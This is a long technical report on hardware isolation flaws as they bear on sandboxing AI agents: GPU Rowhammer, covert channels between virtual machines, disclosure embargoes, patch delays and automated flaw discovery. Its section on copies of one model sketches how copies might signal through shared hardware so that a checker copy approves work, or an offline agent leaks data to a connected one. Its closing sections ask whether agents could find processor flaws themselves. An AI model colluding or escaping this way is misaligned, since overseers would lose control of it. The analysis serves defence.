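The card kept running programs for up to 10 milliseconds after detecting the error, so an attacker could use the corrupted data before the shutdown. The researchers needed less than one millisecond to take over the host when the IOMMU was off. With the IOMMU on, they needed the triple error, because the card keeps running normally after one.

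The most serious result, control of a host with both protections on, depends on a single triple error. But the researchers searched only about one percent of the card's memory, and an attacker could search more. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the attack then took less than two minutes.

### What a well-run server still leaves open

NVIDIA changed its advice after GPUThor. According to OSG (2026), which coordinates shared computing for researchers, NVIDIA now recommends combining ECC with the IOMMU rather than relying on ECC alone. It also recommends using its data center products where security matters more, and monitoring for memory errors and unexpected resets. A new driver does not fully solve the problem.

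Monitoring should work better here than against L1TF Reloaded, which caused no errors. Days of hammering produce many corrected errors, and the card counts them. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, so an operator has to react to the first sharp rise.

The advice to buy data center cards has some support. GPUThor caused no flips on the A10, L4 and L40, or on the A30, which uses HBM. Nobody has published a successful Rowhammer attack on the HBM cards used for the largest AI models, but TRR on DDR5 also looked secure until somebody worked out its design. Earlier laboratory tests flipped bits in HBM2 chips, and ECC inside the memory of cards such as the A100 may hide flips that do occur. The Toronto group thinks those cards might need a more sophisticated attack.

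A server operator can also keep customers' data physically apart. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate part of the card's memory, which blocks the kind of tampering in GPUHammer. The Toronto group did not test whether other Rowhammer attacks would work against this feature. Google considers memory encryption of no real value against Rowhammer unless the system can also detect changes to the encrypted data.

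A newer standard, Per Row Activation Counting (PRAC), addresses the weakness TRRespass exposed. The memory counts activations for every row, rather than tracking a few suspicious ones, and alerts the system when a count gets too high. Google helped develop PRAC and regards it as a reliable defence, but says current DDR5 systems don't support it. Until operators replace those systems, they have to rely on TRR and ECC, which Google says were not enough to stop a determined attacker.

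## Covert channels between separated virtual machines

Two programs that share some part of a machine can signal across an isolation boundary even if the hardware has no flaw, as long as they agree on what the signals mean. Signalling is the weakest kind of breach, because the receiver learns only what the sender chooses to send and neither program gains any new power over the machine. It is also the hardest to stop, because blocking it completely usually means giving up the sharing that makes one large computer cheaper than many small ones.

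### What Lampson asked of a confined program

In his paper on the confinement problem, Lampson pointed out that a customer would probably never notice a program leaking private data, because the program may still do its job perfectly, leaving no wrong answers as evidence.

He first required that the program keep no memory from one use to the next, so that it couldn't save the customer's data and give it to the program's owner later. He then considered total isolation, which bars the program from calling any other program. This would work, but he called it quite impractical because programs need the operating system for almost everything. Even a harmless request can carry a message. For example, if only one program at a time can open a certain file, a second program can learn one bit by checking whether the file is in use.

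Lampson settled on a looser rule that lets a confined program call another program if that program is also confined or the customer trusts it. The customer has to trust the operating system, which must then find and block every channel. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Timing channels were especially difficult to block because any running program may slow its neighbors a little. Lampson proposed letting the customer decide in advance how heavily the program would appear to use the machine. The operating system would then enforce this level by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk reads. He expected this to be inefficient, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might limit its rate instead.

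In a 1975 reply to Lampson, Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty," according to lecture slides from Purdue University.

### Data rates between cloud machines

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) tested whether an attacker on Amazon's EC2 could get a virtual machine onto the same hardware as a particular victim's. This seemed hard because cloud customers could not choose whose virtual machines shared their hardware.

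The researchers used network addresses to work out roughly where Amazon placed each type of virtual machine. They then started a target machine from one account and, within about five minutes, 20 more from another account. In 12 of 30 trials, one of the 20 landed on the same physical machine as the target. Each attempt cost a few dollars, and waiting two days did not lower the success rate. These figures are a poor guide to Amazon's current system, but the experiment showed that an attacker could share a physical machine with a chosen target at low cost.

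The team also sent messages between its own virtual machines through a shared cache, memory bus and disk. The sender either used the hardware heavily or left it alone, and the receiver timed its own requests. The cache carried about 0.2 bits per second. The memory bus and disk carried far less, but the researchers had not tried to make those channels fast.

Eight years later, in *Hello from the Other Side*, Maurice, Weber and colleagues reached 45 kilobytes per second through the cache on the same cloud. The channel worked despite noise from other programs, which some earlier researchers had assumed would make such channels useless. But it needed more than the standard error-correcting codes that others had assumed would easily deal with the noise. Virtual machines take turns on the processor, so a paused receiver misses bits, and a receiver whose sender is paused records bits that nobody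 sent. A single missing bit shifts every bit after it, which ordinary error correction can't repair.

Maurice and colleagues used a method from wireless networks to handle transmission errors. Their programs numbered each piece of the message and sent it again until the receiver asked for the next one. They also added about 10 percent extra data to correct the remaining errors. In tests with 9 megabytes of image data, every bit arrived correctly. The channel was reliable enough to run SSH, a standard program for logging in to a remote computer, between two virtual machines.

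The table includes a memory-bus channel by Wu and colleagues, which Maurice's group used as a comparison. The last column shows how long each channel would take to send a 32-byte encryption key at its published rate.

| Shared hardware on EC2 | Researchers | Bits per second | Time to send a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Ristenpart and colleagues | 0.0005 | 6 days |
| Memory bus | Ristenpart and colleagues | 0.006 | 12 hours |
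| Cache | Ristenpart and colleagues | 0.2 | 21 minutes |
| Memory bus | Wu and colleagues | 100 | 3 seconds |
| Cache, with error correction | Maurice and colleagues | 362,000 | Under a millisecond |

Maurice's group also ran a third virtual machine that put extreme load on the cache. The channel slowed to 34 kilobytes per second but still made no errors. This worked only if the load began after the two programs had established which parts of the cache to use, which they were unlikely to manage under existing load. The fast channel also required both virtual machines to be on the same processor. It relied on how Intel's caches worked at the time, so newer chips may give different rates.

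Protecting the cache would leave other covert channels open. In *Covert Channels through Random Number Generator*, Evtyushkin and Ponomarev built one using the hardware random number generator that all of a processor's cores share. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these attacks, cites others that use the processor's control of its own frequency, current and power.

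### Making the clocks less accurate

A receiver needs a clock to notice that its requests have slowed down. Digital Equipment Corporation tried to deny virtual machines accurate clocks in its VAX security kernel, a hypervisor designed to meet a demanding US government security rating. Hu (1992) describes this method, called fuzzy time, which was first published in 1991.

Gray's *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* describes how fuzzy time slowed a covert channel between two processors that shared a memory bus. Without fuzzy time, a program on one processor could send a program on the other more than 1,000 bits per second by flooding the bus or leaving it idle. Under fuzzy time, the hypervisor held back everything a program might use as a clock, such as timer signals and completed disk requests, and delivered it all together at random intervals that averaged 20 milliseconds.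 The receiver could then take only about 50 readings per second, and the sender couldn't tell when.

Hu reported that less than 10 bits per second still got through. Gray learned that this figure came from a sending and receiving program that Hu's team had written and tested. He pointed out that such a test shows only the minimum a channel can carry, because a better program might send more. Neither he nor Hu could calculate the maximum. *Modelling a Fuzzy Time System* (Trostle, 1993) later predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second in a mathematical model of such a system, and suggested redesigning the scheduler to reduce or close it.

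Fuzzy time used only 5 to 6 percent of the processor's capacity, but it had other drawbacks. Programs lost their accurate clocks, which Gray thought might make fuzzy time unsuitable for systems that have to respond at exact times. Every disk request had to wait for the next tick, and nobody had published how much this slowed responses. The method also used so many random numbers that the designers settled for a weaker generator, and anyone who could predict its output could undo much of the protection.

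### Why noise does not close a channel

A sender can overcome noise by repeating each bit. If the noise flips 40 percent of the signals, no single signal is reliable, but the receiver can take the majority of many copies. Better error-correcting codes are as reliable with less repetition.

Information theory gives the limit. Suppose that each signal is a 0 or a 1, and that noise flips it with probability p, independently of the others. Maurice and colleagues used this model for their channel once they had dealt with the missing and extra bits. The most information that each signal can carry, in bits, is

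C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The table applies this to 1,000 signals per second, about the rate of the unprotected VAX bus. The times are for a perfect code, so a real sender would need somewhat longer.

| Signals flipped | Maximum bits per second | Time to send a 32-byte key |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds |
| 10% | 531 | 0.5 seconds |
| 40% | 29 | 9 seconds |
| 49% | 0.29 | 15 minutes |
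| 50% | 0 | Never |

At a 49 percent error rate, the signals look almost random, but the key still gets through in a quarter of an hour. Capacity reaches zero only at exactly 50 percent, when what the receiver sees no longer depends on what the sender does. An operator must properly separate the two programs to achieve that.

Adding noise can still be worthwhile. A limit of 0.29 bits per second would protect a large file, since one megabyte would take almost a year to send. It would do little to protect a password or a yes-or-no answer.

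### Separating programs in space and time

An operating system can give each program its own part of a large cache by controlling which physical memory the program uses. The sender then can't push the receiver's data out of the cache. *Time Protection* reports that this slowed most benchmark programs on an Intel chip by less than 2 percent. However, programs in different partitions can no longer share one copy of identical data, so an operator who starts hundreds of sandboxes from the same template could need significantly more memory.

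Programs that have separate parts of the cache still share the kernel, and one program can use it to send information to another. In one experiment, a sender transmitted 395 bits per second this way by making different system calls. The receiver detected which parts of the cache the kernel had used to handle them.

For seL4, the kernel with the machine-checked proof, the researchers therefore built a more complete defense called time protection. Each side gets its own copy of the kernel and its own part of the cache. The operating system cannot divide some parts of a processor core, including its smallest cache and its branch predictor, so the kernel clears them whenever it switches sides. Clearing takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data, and this delay could itself be a signal, so the kernel always waits until the longest possible clearing time has passed.

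Without time protection, a receiver on the Intel chip could learn about 4 bits from each signal through the smallest data cache. Time protection reduced this to an amount the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. It also reduced the channel through the next cache from 2.7 bits per signal to 0.05, which would carry five bits per second at 100 signals per second. The researchers suspected that the remaining leak came from the prefetcher, which loads data that it predicts a program will need. Full time protection slowed the programs they tested by at most 5.5 percent.

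This penalty is small compared with what Lipner feared, but the design stops deliberate signalling only if the two sides never run at the same time. Programs on different cores compete for the memory bus, and the researchers thought this channel probably could not be closed on 2018 hardware. They did not try to prevent covert channels in public clouds, because customers' virtual machines can communicate over the internet anyway. The design gives little help to an operator who runs many offline agents at once, since those agents share a memory bus but have no permitted way to communicate.

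Later research has moved some defenses into the processor. *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) found that seL4 could not reliably clear the data cache of a RISC-V processor, because the chip chose pseudo-randomly which entry to replace. Hardware support closed most of the channels, but with one approach a channel sometimes reappeared. *Shield Bash* (Ramkrishnan and McCamant, 2025) combined two proposed hardware protections in a simulation and found that together they opened a new covert channel.

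*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes how to extend seL4's existing proofs to timing channels. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor leaks only what a written contract permits. A typical contract lets timing depend on which memory addresses a program uses. That is enough for carefully written cryptographic code, but it doesn't stop a deliberate sender, which can choose its addresses to encode a message.

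### When both sides are copies of one model

Ristenpart and colleagues noted that covert channels matter when a sandbox is supposed to prevent communication. This is the case when a developer isolates AI agents from one another. An attacker also needs its virtual machines to be on the same hardware, and such a developer may already have put them there. Amazon never put two virtual machines from one account on the same hardware during the 2009 study, but a DeepSeek server can hold hundreds of sandboxes, many of which may run code for copies of the same model.

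The copies would still need a common code. In the experiments on Amazon's cloud, the same researchers wrote the sender and the receiver, so both programs followed the same protocol. Copies of one model might not need to agree on a protocol beforehand. Because they have the same weights, two copies looking for a way to signal might each guess what the other would do and choose the same hardware, timing and code.

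This is an argument rather than a finding, because the covert-channel experiments described here used programs that people had written for the purpose and did not test whether AI models could coordinate like this. There are also reasons to doubt that they could. Copies working on different tasks have different information, and developers usually add some randomness to a model's choices. A small mismatch in timing or code could ruin the message. Both copies would have to try at about the same time, on a server where hundreds of others were creating noise. Even Maurice's programs, which shared a protocol, had trouble finding each other under extreme load.

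On the other hand, the copies might not need to send much. Some developers use one copy of a model to check another's work, and a single bit could tell the checker to approve the work. Even the slow cache channel of 2009 could send one bit in five seconds. A covert channel could also let an offline agent pass data to a copy with internet access. A message achieves much less if every copy on the machine has the same restrictions and information. An operator can therefore reduce the risk by keeping agents with different permissions, and agents that check one another, on separate physical machines.

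## How long the flaws stayed secret and how long fixes took to arrive

An operator can put agents on separate machines at any time, but most other defenses become available only after someone finds a flaw and someone else fixes it. An operator's exposure to a flaw has three stages. At first, nobody knows about the flaw. Then the finders and the vendors know about it but keep it secret under an embargo. Finally, the flaw is public and a fix exists, but the operator is not yet running it.

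The table gives the dates for the main cases. It includes two flaws from 2023, Downfall in Intel chips and Zenbleed in AMD's Zen 2. Both let one program read data that another had left in the registers that a processor uses to handle several numbers at once.

| Flaw | First affected design sold | Vendors told | Published | First fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meltdown | 2010, possibly 1995 | June 1, 2017 | January 3, 2018 | December 2017 |
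| L1TF | 2008 | January 3, 2018 | August 14, 2018 | August 14, 2018 |
| Downfall | 2015 | August 24, 2022 | August 8, 2023 | August 8, 2023 |
| Zenbleed | 2019 | May 15, 2023 | July 24, 2023 | July 20, 2023 |
| Branch Privilege Injection | 2018 | September 2024 | May 13, 2025 | May 2025 |
| Transient scheduler attacks | 2020 | Unknown | July 8, 2025 | About December 2024 (microcode only) |
| VMScape | 2017 | June 2025 | September 11, 2025 | September 11, 2025 |
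| TONTOU | 2017 | February 2026 | August 6, 2026 | August 6, 2026 |
| Branch Target Reuse | Unknown | Unknown | September 29, 2026 | By about the end of July 2026 |

In the TONTOU row, the oldest affected chips date from 2017, but Safe RET, the fix that TONTOU defeats, came out only in August 2023.

### Years in which nobody knew

In every row with enough dates for a comparison, the flaw went unreported for at least five times as long as the embargo lasted. Downfall was in Intel's chips for about seven years before Daniel Moghimi reported it, and Intel then kept it secret for just under a year. Zenbleed went unnoticed for almost four years.

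These figures probably understate the problem, because the table includes only published flaws. An undiscovered flaw that has been in processors since 2010 would have a longer first stage than any flaw listed.

Someone may have known about a flaw before anyone disclosed it publicly. An intelligence agency could have found Meltdown years before its disclosure and used it, and the attack leaves little evidence. The researchers who published Meltdown said they did not know whether anyone had already used it.

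### How the Meltdown embargo ended early

The companies planned to announce Meltdown and Spectre together on January 9, 2018. By then they would have kept the flaws secret for more than seven months, although Google's Project Zero normally publishes after 90 days.

Linux was the weak point in the secrecy because its developers work in public. In the autumn of 2017 they began preparing KAISER, a change to memory tables that also stops Meltdown, for inclusion in the main kernel. Its official purpose was still only to hide the kernel's location. Outsiders noticed that the developers were rushing this large change through over the holidays, even though it slowed computers down and its stated benefit was modest.

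Shortly after Christmas, an AMD engineer submitted a patch to exempt AMD's chips. He explained that they did not allow speculative reads of more privileged data, from which readers could infer that Intel's chips did.

The Register, a technology news site, reported on January 2 that a design flaw in Intel processors was forcing changes to Linux and Windows. The next day a researcher at VU Amsterdam announced that he had reproduced the attack, and Google and the other finders published their findings six days earlier than planned.

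Apple had already shipped protection in December, and Microsoft released an emergency update on January 3. Ubuntu's developers had prepared for the original disclosure date and released their new kernels on January 9, so their users spent six days exposed to a published attack. One of those kernels stopped some computers from starting and needed a replacement.

Zenbleed's embargo also ended early, because AMD published a fix before the agreed disclosure date. The new microcode came out on July 20, 2023, and Tavis Ormandy, the Google researcher who had found the flaw, disclosed it four days later. That microcode covered server chips. AMD planned to release updates for most desktop and laptop chips in the last three months of the year.

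### Whether long embargoes help

The main argument for a long embargo is that no single company can fix a processor flaw. The chip maker writes microcode, computer makers build it into their firmware, and operating system and hypervisor developers change their own software. If the finders published before this work was done, attackers would know about the flaw while operators could do little except switch machines off. An embargo also lets cloud companies protect their hosts before the flaw is made public. When AMD announced a flaw in its Zen 2 chips in May 2026, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported the same day that fixes were already in place across its infrastructure.

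One argument against keeping a flaw secret while fixes are prepared is that someone else may find it in the meantime, as several researchers did with Meltdown. They all reported it, but an attacker working on the same ideas would have had no reason to.

More people learn of a flaw while it is still secret, but some organizations hear earlier than others. The large cloud companies had months to prepare for Meltdown, whereas the developers of FreeBSD, a smaller operating system, heard about it in late December. Intel later told the US Congress that it had not informed the government's computer emergency team before the news broke. A developer that runs AI agents on a large provider's cloud benefits from the provider's early knowledge, while one that runs its own servers usually learns of a flaw when the public does.

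Embargoes can also delay researchers' publications. The Microsoft-led paper on testing isolation boundaries was accepted to the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference, but the embargo delayed its formal publication to the 2026 edition. Oleksenko and colleagues put the text online in July 2025, when AMD disclosed the flaws. The conference's reviewers had presumably read at least part of the findings months before operators could.

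More time does not guarantee a good fix. Intel had more than seven months to prepare for Spectre, yet in January 2018 it had to ask customers to stop installing its new microcode because some computers were restarting unexpectedly. In a worse case, VUSec told Intel in September 2018 about a family of leaks from the chip's internal buffers. Intel released fixes in May 2019, and VUSec warned that they missed some variants. The researchers kept this quiet at Intel's request until a second round of fixes that November, The New York Times reported. For six months, operators who had installed every available fix had good reason to think they were safe but were still vulnerable.

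Secrecy is easiest to justify while no fix exists. Once a fix is in public code, a skilled reader can work backward from it to the flaw, as outsiders did with Meltdown. The embargo then mainly keeps information from operators, who would install the fix sooner if they knew what it was for. This may have happened with Branch Target Reuse, since Linux distributors heard about fixes for older kernels two months before VUSec explained the attack.

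### AMD's transient scheduler attacks

The flaws behind the delayed Microsoft paper show how an embargo can end before anyone knows the full extent of the problem.

When a program reads from memory, an AMD processor often predicts that the data is in its fastest cache and lets the following instructions start at once. If the data isn't available, those instructions can briefly receive leftover data, possibly from another program, before the processor repeats the read, according to AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025). AMD's chips prevent the instructions from using this data to change the cache, so it doesn't leave the trace that Meltdown depended on. But the leftover data can still affect how long other instructions take, and an attacker may be able to work out the data from that timing.

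AMD described two variants. In TSA-L1, the leftover data comes from the L1 data cache, and AMD concluded that it could leak from the kernel to a program, from a hypervisor to a guest, or between two guests. In TSA-SQ, it comes from the queue of data waiting to be written to memory, and AMD thought it was likely to leak only from the kernel to ordinary programs.

To fix the flaw, new microcode makes an existing instruction also clear the leftover data, and the kernel or hypervisor must run that instruction whenever it hands control to less trusted code.

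AMD distributed the microcode half of the fix long before it announced the flaws. Xen's *x86* (2025), an advisory for users of the Xen hypervisor, dates the microcode to about December 2024, when AMD included it in firmware that fixed something else. Anyone who had installed that firmware needed only new software when AMD disclosed the flaws on July 8, 2025. Shipping the microcode early was a good use of the embargo, and it gave outsiders less to study than a Linux patch would have. That advantage may shrink, because in *SKYFALL* researchers recovered decrypted AMD microcode updates from inside the processor.

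The paper described two more leaks. Xen's developers reported that nobody planned to fix them because the exposed registers do not normally hold anything sensitive.

#### The correction about Zen 5

In July 2025, AMD's guidance listed only Zen 3 and Zen 4 as known to be vulnerable. A later passage described most of the next family, which includes Zen 5, as not vulnerable. Software developers who followed the guidance left the protection off on those chips.

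AMD withdrew this assurance in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026) quotes AMD as now saying that Zen 5 processors are "impacted differently from previously characterized AMD processors." Both original variants affect them, as does a third, CVE-2026-0004, which may let a program infer what is in the L1 data cache. For 16 months, a detailed account of the flaws was public while owners of Zen 5 machines were told they didn't need to do anything. Attackers could have used that account to test whether Zen 5 machines were vulnerable.

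Something similar had happened with EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD's chips check that microcode is genuine. AMD first listed Zen 1 to Zen 4 as affected and added Zen 5 a month later, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*. These two cases are a reason to treat "not affected" as provisional, though they don't establish a pattern.

The original fixes also had gaps. In the same week as the correction, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall, an attack that builds on TSA and lets a hostile host read guest data that AMD's memory encryption is supposed to protect. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD's microcode against Skyfall was dated August 12. Server makers were due to receive the complete firmware only in November, and their customers would get it after that.

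#### Who was protected that week

On November 12, 2026, the state of the Zen 5 fixes depended on whose software a machine was running.

| | In place | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Protection between guests, and between guests and their hosts | New processor information for guests, which Google was only starting to send out; some updated images for customers renting whole machines |
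| Xen | Patches for the hypervisor | Installation by each operator |
| Debian | A kernel fix for CVE-2026-0004 in the "unstable" development branch | The same fix in the current release, the previous one and the next one |

The microcode that these fixes need had been publicly available since September 23, seven weeks earlier.

Google's fix covered the boundaries that Google controls as the owner of the host. Inside a customer's virtual machine, one program might still have been able to infer data from another program or from the kernel. The fix therefore protected AI agents from one another if a developer gave each agent its own Google virtual machine, but a developer that ran many agents in containers inside a single virtual machine also had to patch that machine's kernel. Customers who rented whole Zen 5 machines and ran their own hypervisor had to patch it themselves.

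Installing a new kernel and restarting was not enough either, and customers had to stop the virtual machine completely and then start it again. A kernel checks which features the processor has before turning on protections, and in a virtual machine the hypervisor provides that information. AMD's guidance makes hypervisors responsible for reporting to guests that the clearing instruction works. Google began updating this information that week, but a virtual machine receives the update only when the host starts it afresh. Restarting the operating system inside the virtual machine leaves the old information in place, so a patched kernel would still not detect that it could use the protection.

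They also had to do this at the right time. Google did not explain how to tell when the update had reached a particular machine, so anyone who acted too early would have to repeat the process. Customers using the current version of Debian had no reason to do it yet, because Debian had not released a fixed kernel.

Neither Google nor AMD reported that anyone had exploited the flaws. Google rated them medium, and AMD considered the attacks highly complex.

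### Fixes that exist but are not running

Debian's delay that week was not unusual. Tenable's *CVE-2024-36357*, an entry for TSA-L1 as first disclosed, links to notices from Debian's long-term support team dated October 2025, three months after publication. Fixes for software flaws can also be slow. On May 14, 2026, Google announced a Linux kernel bug that let programs break out of containers. It had fixed versions for customers running Ubuntu on its container service on July 16, nine weeks later.

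Some software releases never get a fix. Debian's *CVE-2025-54518* covers the Zen 2 flaw that Google had fixed across its infrastructure on the day of publication. Debian fixed Xen in its newer releases but will not fix it in bullseye, released in 2021, because it no longer supports Xen there.

The severity ratings that organizations use to decide what to fix first can also be misleading for sandboxes. In April 2026, researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany reported a leak in the part of AMD's older chips that divides fractional numbers. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-54505* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 2 out of 10. Debian's *CVE-2025-54505* lists it as a minor issue for Xen in bookworm, the 2023 release, and Debian issued no special update for it. Ratings like these give weight to the attacker's need to run code on the machine first, which an agent in a sandbox can already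 do.

Many operators could easily have missed the same flaw in the first days after it became public. Xen's *x86* (2026) disclosed it on April 17 with patches but without a number in the public vulnerability catalog. AMD published the number ten days later. Until then, companies that find missing fixes by scanning for these numbers could not have found this one. AMD had reserved the number in July 2025, which suggests the flaw was kept secret for about nine months. That is only a rough guide, since companies can reserve numbers before they know how they will use them.

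A fix can also fail to load. Vates (2026), which makes a server system based on Xen, warned customers that a new AMD microcode update would not load on machines with firmware from before about November or December 2024. The update also required a recent version of Xen. An operator could install the update on an old server and not realize, without checking afterward, that the server was still unprotected.

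The number of fixes makes such checks harder. In the week of the Zen 5 correction, Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories covering over 200 flaws, and Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, noted that some of the fixes were still pending or unavailable. Most of the flaws were ordinary software bugs in products such as graphics drivers, but an operator has to read the advisories to find the few that affect a sandbox.

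#### Fixes turned off for speed

Some operators have a fix and choose not to use it. Linux has a single setting that turns off nearly all of its optional protections against processor flaws, and people use it on computers where they trust every program. Intel let customers opt out of the Downfall fix, which could slow some scientific and graphics programs by as much as half. In its guidance on TSA, AMD recommended that administrators weigh their own risks before deciding whether to apply the fix.

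These choices are reasonable on a machine that runs only its owner's software. They become dangerous if somebody later uses the same machine, or a copy of its settings, to run code from an AI agent. Research computing clusters are an obvious example, because their owners care a lot about speed and have traditionally trusted their users.

Sometimes the software's supplier removes the protections. In 2025 Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, removed protections against Spectre from the software that lets programs run general computations on Intel graphics processors. The change applied from Ubuntu 25.10, released that October, and was expected to increase speed by up to 20 percent. Intel agreed with the change and already distributed its own version without the protections.

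Canonical's security team and Intel reasoned that the Linux kernel now dealt with Spectre, so a second layer of protection in the graphics software was no longer worth the slowdown it caused. Nobody has published an attack that the removed protections would have stopped, so the decision may well have been right. But it made the graphics software depend entirely on the kernel's defenses, and within a year TONTOU and Branch Target Reuse had got past some of those defenses on the main processor. Neither attack involved graphics, but they show that the kernel's defenses were less reliable than they appeared in 2025. Users who installed the new version of Ubuntu got this trade-off by default, and many probably never heard about it.

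### What faster patching can shorten

Faster patching shortens only the last of the three stages, when a fix exists but the operator hasn't installed it. A shorter embargo would reduce the second stage, but if the finders publish before the fixes are ready, operators face a public attack with no defense. Only looking harder for flaws can shorten the first stage. The Zen 5 mistake belongs partly in the first stage, because the attack was public but AMD had not recognized that it worked on those chips, so even an operator who installed every patch immediately would have been exposed for the whole 16 months.

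The time an operator takes to install a fix is a small part of the total exposure. An operator who had used Intel's earliest Downfall-affected chips since 2015 had been exposed for eight years when the fix came out. Taking another month to install it would have added about 1 percent.

That comparison makes patching look less useful than it is, because the danger varies from month to month. An attacker has to discover the flaw before it is published, but afterward anyone can read how it works, and researchers often release demonstration code. The month after publication may be riskier than all the earlier years combined, at least where the likely attackers reuse other people's methods.

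An AI agent without internet access knows about published flaws only up to the end of its training data. Developers usually take months to train and release a model, so an operator who installs fixes within a few weeks could close most published flaws before any model has learned about them. Installing fixes quickly would not stop an agent from exploiting a new flaw it found by itself.

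## Whether an AI model could find such a flaw

Finding a processor flaw takes several skills: suspecting a leak, measuring it on a real chip, explaining its cause, and making it reliable enough to steal something useful. People often manage some of these but not others. Anders Fogh correctly suspected Meltdown but could not measure it. Trujillo and Yan measured and explained TONTOU's effect on Intel chips but built a complete attack only on an AMD chip.

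An agent using a published flaw could skip much of this work, because the finders have already explained the cause. With an unknown flaw, it would have to do all of the work itself or use a tool for part of it. The evidence that AI can do this work is stronger for some parts than for others.

### Tools that need little insight

Suspicion is hard to automate, but researchers can search for flaws without it by fuzzing, in which a computer runs huge numbers of random programs and checks for something that should not happen. Somebody still has to define what should not happen. A difference in timing proves little by itself, because processors constantly vary their timing for harmless reasons.

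Revizor, which Oleksenko and others published in 2022, tests a chip against a contract, a written statement of what a program may reveal. It runs a random program on different inputs that should be indistinguishable under the contract. If the cache traces differ, the chip has leaked more than the contract allows.

*This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (2023), a survey of the field, describes Revizor alongside five other automated tools for testing finished chips. Some were built for narrower purposes. Transynther, for example, checked whether a chip was vulnerable to variants of Meltdown and of a related family of leaks.

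Oleksenko's group later extended Revizor's approach to isolation boundaries, and that version found the transient scheduler attacks.

Tavis Ormandy found Zenbleed in 2023 with a different comparison. His fuzzer ran random programs normally, then again while preventing the processor from working ahead. Both runs should have given the same result, but on Zen 2 chips they sometimes did not. Zenbleed was unusually easy to detect this way because the leaked data appeared directly in registers, whereas most flaws related to Spectre show up only in timing.

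Fuzzilicon, a research tool from 2025, also records which parts of the processor's microcode each test reaches, so that it can target untested parts. It found two previously unknown speculative execution flaws in Goldmont, an older Intel design. Researchers had already worked out how to modify Goldmont's microcode, which they cannot do on most chips.

*TREVEX* (2026) reports that people had found most attacks of this kind by hand. Earlier automated tools either looked only for variants of known attacks or needed information that outsiders often lack, such as the chip's design files. The paper's new tool looks for any data that moves unexpectedly between programs or privilege levels during speculative execution.

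The researchers ran it on 20 processor designs from Intel, AMD and the Chinese company Zhaoxin. It reliably detected known flaws on the machines that had them and revealed gaps in the makers' lists of affected chips. It also found a new flaw, the leak in AMD's dividing unit that became public in April 2026. The researchers showed that an ordinary program, or even a malicious website, could use this flaw to read operating system data. AMD judged the practical risk limited because the flaw exposes only certain kinds of data.

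The tool also found a way to feed false values into calculations on AMD chips. The researchers first reported this as a new flaw, but AMD replied that it belonged to one that had been in the public catalog since 2021. The tool could detect the chip's faulty behavior, but people had to work out what it meant and whether it was already known.

A tool can therefore find a new processor flaw without using a language model and without anyone suspecting the flaw beforehand. This makes the task easier for a model too, since one that can write and run programs could use such a tool or build its own. The tools still contain a lot of human insight, however. People drew on earlier attacks to decide what *TREVEX* would look for, so it might miss a flaw unlike any of them.

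#### Learning which programs to try

Most random programs reveal nothing, so most fuzzing attempts are wasted. Reinforcement learning, in which a program is rewarded for good results and adjusts its later choices, could reduce this waste. In 2025, researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute tried it with a system called μRL, which they rewarded for finding instruction sequences that leaked data during speculative execution. On two Intel designs, it found sequences that the researchers had not known to be leaky. They presented these as initial results, and using a leaky sequence to steal another program's data would take much more work.

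AI developers could probably use reinforcement learning to train a language model to find leaks, although μRL was a specialized system rather than a language model. They already train language models this way on programming and mathematics, partly because a computer can check the answers. A computer can also score a leak automatically by counting how many secret bytes came through.

### Working out how a chip behaves

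*ProcReverser* tested whether language-model agents could infer a chip's hidden design from experiments, as Horn had to do for his Spectre attacks. The researchers wrote 26 questions about features that matter for Spectre, such as how many return addresses a chip can store. To answer them, the agents had to design experiments, run programs on the chip and interpret the measurements.

All the agents used one model, GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The researchers tested them on two real RISC-V processors and on one simulated by the program gem5. They ran five attempts at each question they could score.

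| Target | Questions scored | Correct attempts | Questions answered correctly at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| XuanTie C910, a real chip | 16 | 65 of 80 | 15 |
| gem5, a simulated chip | 20 | 83 of 100 | 20 |

The C910 result is hard to interpret because the chip's design is public. The researchers took their reference answers partly from that design and partly from the study that demonstrated Spectre on RISC-V. They did not give the agents these answers, but the model may have read some of the source material in training.

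The simulated chip is a better test because the researchers could change its settings and hide them from the agents. In one case they set the chip to hold 8 return addresses and then 16. The agents measured 7.65 and 15.75, and gave the right answer both times. The model could not have remembered the change from its training data. But a simulator lacks much of the noise that makes real chips hard to measure.

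On the other real chip, SiFive's P550, the agents reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions, though some were only partial. The researchers did not score these conclusions against independent answers. One of the clearest findings concerned prefetching, which is loading data into the cache before a program reads it. After a program read memory in order, the next piece of data was already in the cache about 77 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent after it read the same memory in shuffled order.

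One of the three questions left open on the P550 was whether the branch predictor keeps predictions from different privilege levels apart, a central question for Spectre variant 2. On the C910, the agents failed in all five attempts to determine how far the chip runs ahead before it discards wrongly predicted work. That distance limits how much an attacker can do before the work is discarded.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on the system around it. When a single agent did all the work, the same model was correct in 17.5 percent of attempts on the C910 and 18 percent on the simulated chip. Dividing the work among several agents raised both rates to about 70 percent. A mandatory check on the evidence added another 12.5 percentage points on the C910 and 11 on the simulated chip.

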